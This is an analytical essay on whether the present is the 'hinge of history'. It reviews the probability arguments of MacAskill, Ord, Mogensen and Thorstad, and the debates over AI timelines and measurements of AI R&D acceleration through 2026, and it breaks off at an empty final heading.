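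Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, because the odds rise from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9. MacAskill rounds this factor to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, but this doesn't affect the result.) A good randomised trial has a factor of about 3, so fifteen independent trials would be enough if they all pointed the same way. But the evidence for a time of perils or a lock-in consists of informal arguments about future events, and MacAskill noted that few outside critics had examined those arguments closely.

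MacAskill had first made his case in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The post gives a second estimate of the strength of the evidence, based on history. People living at a real hinge would almost certainly see signs of it. Suppose that people in just one of the past 100 centuries saw equally convincing signs and were wrong. The false alarm rate is then about 1 in 100, so the signs have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. He thought one century was a conservative guess, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars.

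This estimate is rough because nobody has counted the false alarms, and some of the events on his list may have been about as influential as they seemed. It also treats every reason for thinking the present is special as one vague impression, though some are measurements, such as the rate of economic growth, that earlier centuries could not have matched.

### A pack of cards in perfect order

People are often right to believe improbable things. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so any particular order is extremely improbable in advance, yet anyone who watches the cards being dealt can be confident of the order they saw. Because improbability alone is not enough to reject a claim, MacAskill added that the hinge claim is also "fishy".

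He compared it to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, from the two of clubs up to the last ace. If somebody shuffled the pack, this order is as likely as any other. But the obvious alternative is that nobody shuffled it. Even if the chance of that was only one in a million beforehand, a perfect sequence makes it overwhelmingly likely.

Bad reasoning is the equivalent of a missed shuffle. Suppose the prior for being at the hinge is 1 in 100 million, and only one careful thinker in a thousand would wrongly conclude that they are at it. The mistaken thinkers would outnumber the correct ones by 100,000 to 1. MacAskill expected a higher error rate than that, partly because present events are easier to see than future ones. He also suspected his own motives, because he wants the world to do more about extinction risk, and people who want that benefit if others believe the risk is high.

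The argument's strength depends on the prior. If the prior were 1 in 20 and the error rate still one in a thousand, people who were right would outnumber those who were mistaken by about 50 to 1.

One could reply that the present only has to be enormously influential, even if some later time is more so. MacAskill answered that longtermists should then save their money for that later time. He partly accepted a different reply, that a donor only needs to compare the present with times the money can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. He still thought it unlikely in advance that the best time in that period is now, but the odds against it are no longer astronomical. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a set of notes on his chapter, supposes that altruists should spend their money in some 20-year period within the next thousand years. The chance that this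 period is now is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50, which ordinary evidence could overcome.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill also offered an argument that does not need a prior. He considered an educated European in 1600 with money to spend on the long-run future. This person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also thought slavery was natural. They did not know that asteroids could hit the Earth, and could have done nothing about it even if they had. MacAskill concluded that this person would have done better to leave the money to people today.

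The comparison with 1970 is closer, because by then people could know about dangers from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If growing knowledge has made people more influential, and knowledge keeps growing, future people will be more influential than people today. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which is somewhat at odds with his view that the decisive centuries have already begun.

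This would not mean saving forever, because MacAskill expected learning to slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve.

A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* pointed out that Turing, von Neumann and Good had discussed the dangers of AI decades earlier, and that people were already worried about engineered plagues in the early twentieth century. The commenter also argued that the first money in a neglected field does the most good. For example, founding the field of AI safety was worth more per person than making it 1% bigger, and eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than today's global health projects. So knowledge improves, but people also use up the best opportunities. MacAskill fairly replied that donors at the time could not have known smallpox eradication would succeed when so much other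 aid had failed.

The argument also assumes that values improve over time. If values change without improving, a Victorian had little reason to leave money to people with modern values. In 2019 MacAskill acknowledged this and said he leaned toward the view that some moral beliefs are really better than others.

A more basic problem is that the trend cannot continue past extinction or lock-in. If influence rises until one of these happens, the people living just before it will be the most influential. Extending the trend by several centuries therefore assumes that neither will happen soon, which is the point in dispute.

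### A single planet and unusually fast growth

MacAskill gave two arguments on the other side and took both seriously. One is that everybody still lives on a single planet. If humanity spreads to the stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that, so the present is objectively unusual. One disaster could reach everyone, and any given sum of money is an unusually large share of all resources. People can also talk to almost anyone else immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

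He thought this should count strongly in favour of the hinge claim, with some limits. Living on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he put the yearly risk of a major collision at only about one in 100 million. It would give much less protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there. Humanity may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, and everyone alive in that time would have the same advantage.

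He considered the argument from economic growth the strongest. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times the present world economy, so rapid growth can occupy only a small part of a long history. If the future depends on how people handle certain inventions, those inventions are most likely to arrive while technology is advancing quickly.

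Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth. Then there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is only 0.1% per century. The argument is a reason to favour the next few thousand years over the distant future, but it is little reason to favour this century in particular. MacAskill added that fast change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces what longtermists can achieve.

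In 2019 MacAskill gave a final probability of 0.1% to 1% that this is the most influential century, and called the range "very made-up and very unstable". The chapter gives no final figure. Moving from the post's prior of 1 in 100,000 to that range requires a Bayes factor of about 100 to 1,000. So MacAskill treated a few broad facts about growth and planets as at least as strong as "decisive" evidence. This makes it harder to insist that an informal argument can never be that strong. In 2022 he concluded that the most influential people probably had yet to be born, though he has since changed his view.

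### Ord's prior for events that happen only once

Ord replied in a comment under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is the wrong one. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and either would prevent anything similar later. The probability assigned to a century should therefore be smaller the further away that century is. If the chance is known to be 1% per century, for example, the event has a 1% chance of coming in the first century but only a 0.37% chance of coming in the hundredth, because it would probably have happened already.

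If nobody knows the chance per century, there is a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace. Treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* centuries without the event, the chance that it comes in the next one is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Ord preferred a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two rules give chances of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of years, because so many people are alive now. By his estimate, the next century will contain about a twentieth as much human life as all of history so far, which raises those chances to about 5% and 2.5%.

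MacAskill gave several answers:

- Applied to the strongest person ever, Laplace's rule would tell the first human to be 50% confident of holding the title, even if billions of people were certain to follow.
- The probabilities do not add up. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them a combined 75% chance of including the most influential person, when the answer has to be 100%.
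- The result depends on when one starts counting. Starting from the Industrial Revolution or from the first mammals gives very different numbers.
- The rule implies that a lock-in should have happened long ago.

Ord accepted that the last point was a problem, since Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event. He also agreed that someone who began by taking both priors seriously might have to discount Ord's heavily for this reason. But he said he would not use the rule for properties such as strength when the total population is fixed. He would use it only if nobody had much idea how many people were to come, or if an event at one time ruled out later ones, as extinction does. He also objected that MacAskill's prior seemed to make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence.

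Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions. Ord's rule estimates the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill's estimates the chance that particular people are among the most influential ever. Ord's 5% looks too high as an answer to MacAskill's question, because a decisive event may come without anyone being able to affect it. But if extinction did come this century, it would not be surprising if this century had also been the most influential. None of MacAskill's objections refutes Ord's weaker claim that the prior should decline over time. MacAskill agreed that early people are more likely to be influential, but thought Ord's version was too extreme.

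### Whether the surprise is being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that MacAskill should have been more suspicious of our living so early in history than of our living in its most influential century. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first hundred billion is about 1 in 10 trillion, yet everyone alive today is near the start of any such history. Shlegeris estimated that about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as being this early.

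He thought there were good reasons to expect early times to matter most. A single catastrophe could wipe out a small population on one planet but not a civilisation spread across distant galaxies. A species may also have to develop protective technologies before its dangerous ones destroy it. If early times do matter most, anybody who accepts that the future is long and that they live near its start has already accepted most of what makes the hinge claim improbable.

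If the future is long, a person picked at random from all of history would almost never live this early, so the self-sampling assumption alone suggests that the future is short. Many philosophers avoid this "doomsday argument" by adding the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible worlds with more people in them and so cancels the effect. MacAskill accepts this addition but thinks that it leaves open who has the most influence. Shlegeris suggested a different response to the argument, that people who seem to live early in history are really in a computer simulation of it.

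Much of this disagreement is about when to count the same facts. MacAskill treats the single planet and the small population as evidence, while Shlegeris includes them in his prior. Both methods should give the same answer if they count each fact once and give it full weight.

Shlegeris also argued that the prior counts against saving. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who live early can do far more good by investing than almost anyone who comes later, so they would be exceptional too. MacAskill's definition excludes the good that people do by investing. But a prior that casts doubt on exceptional power through spending should cast just as much doubt on exceptional power through saving.

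### Mogensen on averages and investment

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill had replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live, so anyone who knew that version to be true would know that humanity was going to survive and would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit called the period dangerous because survival was uncertain.

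One could fix this by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but that changes the prior, because the average of 1/*N* is different from 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a party has 1 guest or 100, and one person will be there either way. Their chance of being the host's favourite guest is the average of 100% and 1%, which is 50.5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of guests, which is also 50.5, would give only about 2%.

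For influence, let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If *N* were known, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. As it is unknown, the prior is E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over all the possibilities. Mogensen supposed that there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes

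0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

The prior is therefore at least 1 in 77,000, even if the other 90% goes to a future so vast that it adds almost nothing. This is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

The table shows how much evidence it would take to raise each starting probability to 1 in 10. The rows concern different claims, so their starting probabilities can differ without contradicting each other.

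| Claim | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential of 10²⁴ people (MacAskill) | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| The same, with 10¹⁴ people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Among the million most influential, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most about 8,600 |
| A decisive event this century, counting centuries (Ord) | 1 in 2,000 | about 220 |
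| The best 20 years for spending in the next 1,000 are now | 1 in 50 | about 5 |
| A decisive event this century, counting lives (Ord) | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

Mogensen's correction is right, but it helps the hinge claim less than 13 orders of magnitude suggests. The claim still needs evidence that favors it by a factor of 8,600, which is a great deal. Nearly all of the added probability comes from the case in which humanity soon dies out, where being among the million most influential people still to come only requires being among the million most influential alive today. If the future is long, the self-sampling prior is as tiny as before. A last generation is important because of the long future it could have saved, and a calculation that counts only the people who actually live leaves that future out.

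Mogensen also attacked the argument from growing knowledge. MacAskill says influentialness depends on how much good people could do, judged by today's probabilities. Mistaken beliefs about witches or slavery would then not make someone in 1600 less influential, because those beliefs affect what the person would choose, not what they could do. To repair the argument, Mogensen suggested asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to predict their choices and today's beliefs to judge the results.

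He found the distinction between spending and investing harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investing. But he also says that people in 1600 had few good ways to spend directly, with shaping lasting religious values as a possible exception, and that looks much like recruiting. If investing instead means using resources for the sake of the far future, then everything longtermists recommend is investing, and they have no choice to make between spending and investing.

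Even a clear trend may not matter to the choice between spending and saving. Suppose that in 1900 a unit of resources did 10 units of good whether people spent or invested it, and that today it does 100 either way. Spending has become ten times as effective, but a donor still has no reason to prefer saving. The choice depends on the gap between the two options today, and MacAskill did not compare that gap across history. This is a serious weakness in his case for saving, although it gives no reason to think the present is special.

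### Thorstad on high risk and a short future

Thorstad questioned the time of perils from another direction, using a simple model that he took from Ord. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. With a 0.1% risk it is worth 999.

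If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the chance of reaching the end of the century rises by 2 percentage points. Reaching it is worth 5*v*, counting this century and the 4 expected to follow, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If the risk were only 2% per century, cutting it by a tenth would add 0.2 points to the chance of reaching something worth 50*v*, which is again 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

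The result changes if the risk later falls. The table shows the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18% this century, when the risk stays at 20% for a given number of centuries and then drops permanently.

| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
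| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3.0*v* |

So the perils have to be short, and the period after them has to be very safe. In the published version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that risk every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a lot to improve it. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

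Thorstad doubted the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would mostly protect people from natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economics researcher, had built a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and others mainly fear new technologies. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.

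These doubts do not rule out a time of perils, and reducing risk can be valuable even if we are unsure that we live in one. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries of human life, 160 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

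Thorstad left aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the perils itself and so make later centuries safer, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He thought this raised too many questions to settle in a paper.

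## The dispute over whether AI makes this era the exception, since 2021

Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already argued in a series of essays in 2021 that AI could make this "the most important century" for humanity.

### Karnofsky's most important century

Karnofsky's argument has three steps:

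1. People, or digital minds descended from them, could eventually settle the whole galaxy.
2. AI that automates research could bring the necessary technology within this century.
3. Whoever runs the settlement could fix its values for billions of years, which would be value lock-in on the largest scale.

The second step depends on a theory of economic growth. For most of history a bigger economy fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said that accelerating growth could return if people learned to copy or automate what humans do to move the economy forward. In the 2021 series he estimated a more than 10% chance that AI able to do this would exist by 2036, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

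In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky admits that he doubted all this for years because it made his own time sound absurdly special. He came to think that the alternatives sound just as strange. If humanity takes 100,000 years to settle the galaxy, that delay is less than one pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's billions of years of history, and people alive now are still among the first of an enormous number. Karnofsky put the chance that humanity never settles the galaxy at more than 50%, but he thought that being nearly sure of it would take "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, the certainty of extinction, or aliens.

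This is a good answer to anyone who rejects Karnofsky's forecast only because it makes the present special, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the twenty-first century is the decisive one. If the decisive century were equally likely to be any of the 1,000 in a 100,000-year period, the chance that it is this one would be 0.1%. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view lacks "the same urgency for our generation". Whether alignment work can wait depends on how long the delay is, and a delay that matters for this decision is too short to see on his chart.

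*The most important century is not unlikely* says the usual first reaction to the series is to ask "What are the chances?" Karnofsky replies, much as Shlegeris does, that the surprising part is that we live so early, which most views of the future also imply. Another objection is that earlier generations may have had better chances to influence AI, for example by affecting who won the world wars. Karnofsky answers that the effects of such actions were too chaotic for anyone to predict. In MacAskill's terms, those times may have been pivotal but not influential.

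### The temporal Copernican principle

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer criticised the historian Yuval Noah Harari for saying that AI would soon transform human life. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. deBoer wanted commentators to assume, similarly, that they do not live at a privileged time.

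deBoer compared a long life, 100 years, with a conservative estimate of 300,000 years for human existence, including 50,000 still to come. He gave the share as 0.33% and asked why anyone would assume that this slice was special. The correct figure is 0.033%, so the error weakened his case. He also thought that growth had slowed sharply since about 1970 and that human psychology inclines people to overrate their own time. He allowed that some generation might live at a special moment, but wanted extraordinary evidence for any claim that one did.

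The blogger Scott Alexander was among those deBoer had criticized. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander points out that the Petrov incident of 1983, which he considers the closest humanity has come to destroying itself, happened during deBoer's lifetime. By deBoer's reasoning, the chance of that was well under one in a thousand. Alexander thought the mistake was to treat every kind of event as equally likely at any time. New weapons, for example, were much more likely to appear in the twentieth century than between 184,500 and 184,400 BC.

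| What the event keeps pace with | Example | Share within one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| Number of people | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological progress | The most important invention so far | about 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, a figure deBoer himself had given. Alexander's 15% is a rougher estimate. World output tripled during deBoer's life, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two-thirds of all absolute growth happened in that time. Alexander preferred to measure proportional growth, because he thought a rise from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than a rise from 10,000 to 10,100. That gave about 20%. A similar calculation with total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy gets from the same labour and equipment, gave 15%, although he was judging by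 eye from a published paper.

The economist Robin Hanson defines a "singularity" as a change in the economy as large as the arrival of farming or industry. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubled 15% and got a prior of about 30% that another comes within a lifetime. He noted that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, but he did not know how to turn that figure into a forecast.

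He also warned against relying on any prior for long. For example, a newborn has only a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure.

### Whether progress is the right clock

The Industrial Revolution offers a rough test of Alexander's method. Someone born in 1740 who lived to 60 saw the world economy grow by perhaps a third, or 0.4 of a doubling. It had doubled about seven times since farming began, and there had been one revolution. Measuring time by economic doublings would therefore have given this person about a 6% chance of seeing another, while measuring it in years would have given about 0.02%. The Industrial Revolution did begin in that lifetime, which favours doublings over years by a factor of around 250. The test is not quite fair, because everyone choosing between these measures today already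 knows when the revolutions came.

The 30% figure is shakier. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, which is 20% of all proportional growth only if the economy has doubled just eight times, from a starting size of about $500 billion. The world economy was roughly that large five hundred years ago, long after farming began. If instead five million people lived on the equivalent of $1,000 a year each just before farming, the economy has since doubled between 14 and 15 times. DeBoer's lifetime then contains 11% of the growth, and Alexander's method gives 22%. Counting people instead would give 14%. Absolute growth would give 133%, which cannot be a probability, so that measure, at least, is wrong.

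All of these figures cover deBoer's life so far, during which no third revolution came. A forecast depends on future growth. If the economy triples again in the next four decades, the answer is about the same, but if growth slows, as deBoer expects, it is lower.

Timing revolutions by this clock is also circular, because its speed depends on the events it is supposed to time. Farming and industry themselves changed the pace of progress. On the same rough figures, the economy doubled seven or eight times between the start of farming and the start of industry, and it has doubled about seven times since. These similar counts are weak evidence that a third revolution is due, because two revolutions give only one interval to measure.

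The same difficulty affects graphs of AI progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no true scale on which each step is an equal increase. Progress that looks exponential on one benchmark may look flat on another.

Despite these problems, Alexander's argument still answers deBoer, because every reasonable way of measuring time gives a chance hundreds of times larger than 0.03%. A prior of 10% to 30% seems fair. But that prior covers a revolution of any kind, and it is about whether one is imminent, not whether the people living through it can influence what follows. The weavers and farmers who lived through the Industrial Revolution had no special power over what came after it.

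### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He had earlier argued that the most influential people had probably yet to be born. That argument took what forecasters call an outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, while an inside view uses a model of how the particular case works. In January 2020, for example, the outside view was that life would go on much as before, but anyone who modelled how quickly coronavirus infections were growing could see that it would not.

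MacAskill had been informally keeping score between the two approaches since 2017, and wished he had done so more formally. He thought that people he knew who took the inside view had been right about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the falling cost of solar power and the pace of AI, and that some had made a lot of money by betting on their views.

That regret matters because a tally of this kind has to include the misses. If good inside-view forecasters are right 80% of the time and poor ones 40%, good forecasters are 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to get four forecasts right. But if the same people also made six failed forecasts that nobody remembered, the result reverses. Poor forecasters are three times as likely to make each failed forecast, so they are about 45 times as likely to produce the whole record. MacAskill named four successes and no failures, and no one has published the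 full list.

His second reason was better evidence about AI itself. By 2025 models were doing fairly well on benchmarks that tested their ability to do machine-learning research, which an intelligence explosion would need first. In 2017 there had been nothing comparable to measure.

His third reason was that AI's share of the economy can rise from tiny to large only once, and progress should be unusually quick while spending can still grow fast enough to drive that rise. Suppose AI companies take in 0.1% of world output and their revenue grows fourfold each year. After five years their revenue would exceed world output, so growth at that pace must stop before then. Actual growth has been roughly this fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025,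 and at an annual rate of eightfold during 2026.

This is the most convincing of the three, because its reason for singling out the present decade doesn't depend on how it feels to live in it. It also implies that if the surge in spending ends before AI can do what human researchers do, progress should slow, and the chance of a breakthrough in any later year should fall. People who expect AI soon mention this implication less often.

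MacAskill conceded that superforecasters do not share many of his new views and tend to extend broad trends, as he used to. Their disagreement counts against his views, but less than it would have a few years earlier, because superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the olympiad result it achieved in July 2025.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest sceptical account of AI's near future is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan has said that AI could be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. They therefore accept something close to a singularity as Hanson defines it. They disagree with Karnofsky about how fast it will happen and who will be in control.

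Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and firms adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect large economic effects to take decades. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, and describe their forecast as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why they struggle to find a middle ground with people who expect an intelligence explosion.

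Narayanan (2026) presented newer evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?* at a machine-learning conference in July. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy on two benchmarks rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. Both agents score 70% on the usual benchmarks, but a company can use the first and often can't use the second.

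He also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes writing and debugging code ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the time it used to. Even if writing and debugging were instant, the engineer would be only 1.5 times as fast.

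Narayanan finds slow institutions reassuring because AI has to pass through them before it changes much. MacAskill agrees that they are slow, but this worries him because people need them to respond. In his interview, he imagined the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years while people still thought at their normal speed. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day.

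Which side is right probably depends on how AI is used. A new drug has to go through years of trials, even if AI designed it. But a company can use AI to build better AI without anyone else adopting it, so slow adoption offers little protection against the scenario that alignment researchers fear most. Narayanan replies that self-improvement in a laboratory would not automatically lead to AI with human creativity, or to superintelligence.

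### Hanson and earlier automation booms

Hanson was also on deBoer's list, although he has long been sceptical of AI booms. He left physics for AI research in 1984, at the height of the excitement about expert systems, and saw that excitement end. In 2016 he predicted on his blog that the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would also bust.

Americans had feared that machines would cause mass unemployment in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s, and each time the fear passed. In 2020 Keller Scholl and Hanson published a test of whether the latest boom was different. They used 1,505 expert reports on how far 832 kinds of American job had been automated between 1999 and 2019, and found no sign of a revolution. The job features that best predicted automation were the same at the end of the period as at the start, and increases in automation predicted no change in pay or employment.

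Their data stop three years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether language models broke the pattern. The record also consists of only three false alarms and no successes, from which Laplace's rule still gives the next alarm a one-in-five chance of being right. Hanson expects a change as large as the arrival of farming or industry at some point, but he disagrees with people who think they can see it starting.

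### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks were largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

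The same researchers also gave models tasks that need judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

On the day METR published these results, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proof and a study of AI speeding up AI research alarmed many people in the industry.

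In July Narayanan had said that AI might be creative in narrow areas such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that language models were "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of science. The proof seriously weakens that claim. It does less damage to his theory, which predicts that AI will do best where a machine can check the answer, because no field fits that description better than mathematics. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude overtook him towards the end.

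AI has done much worse at research without a checkable answer. Kapoor's team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors scored the results at 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a *Nature* story. The system ran hundreds of experiments without trouble, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and left much of its time and money unused. Some researchers thought better tools and checks around the model would have fixed some of these problems.

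*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Two papers and one technique are a very small sample, and both experiments predate the newest models, but their results are consistent with those from METR's judgement tasks.

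### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion requires AI to accelerate AI research. In autumn 2026, outsiders tried for the first time to measure this acceleration inside a leading company, when METR studied Anthropic. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR found a "1.9-fold acceleration" on the company's own index of benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

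METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI worked only by shortening tasks that people used to do, it would have had to remove at least 41% of the work, which is more than the third that Narayanan allows for coding.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

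The estimate still changed forecasts. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 puts actual progress five months ahead of that scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now all expect it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As with Good's machines, that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and one measurement of speed can't show which.

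Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

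Both statements could be true. AI may be doing a large share of the work while improvements get harder to find, which would keep progress at its old rate. Otherwise, things may have changed within two months, or an executive may have spoken loosely about a product. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the forecasts with the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's own account, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is consistent with this. Its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding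 tasks involved in running its models.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they will reach today's benchmark figure in a year and a half. Naam's more important finding is that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the gap keeps growing, benchmarks will become less and less useful for predicting when AI can replace researchers.

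### Which side predicted what

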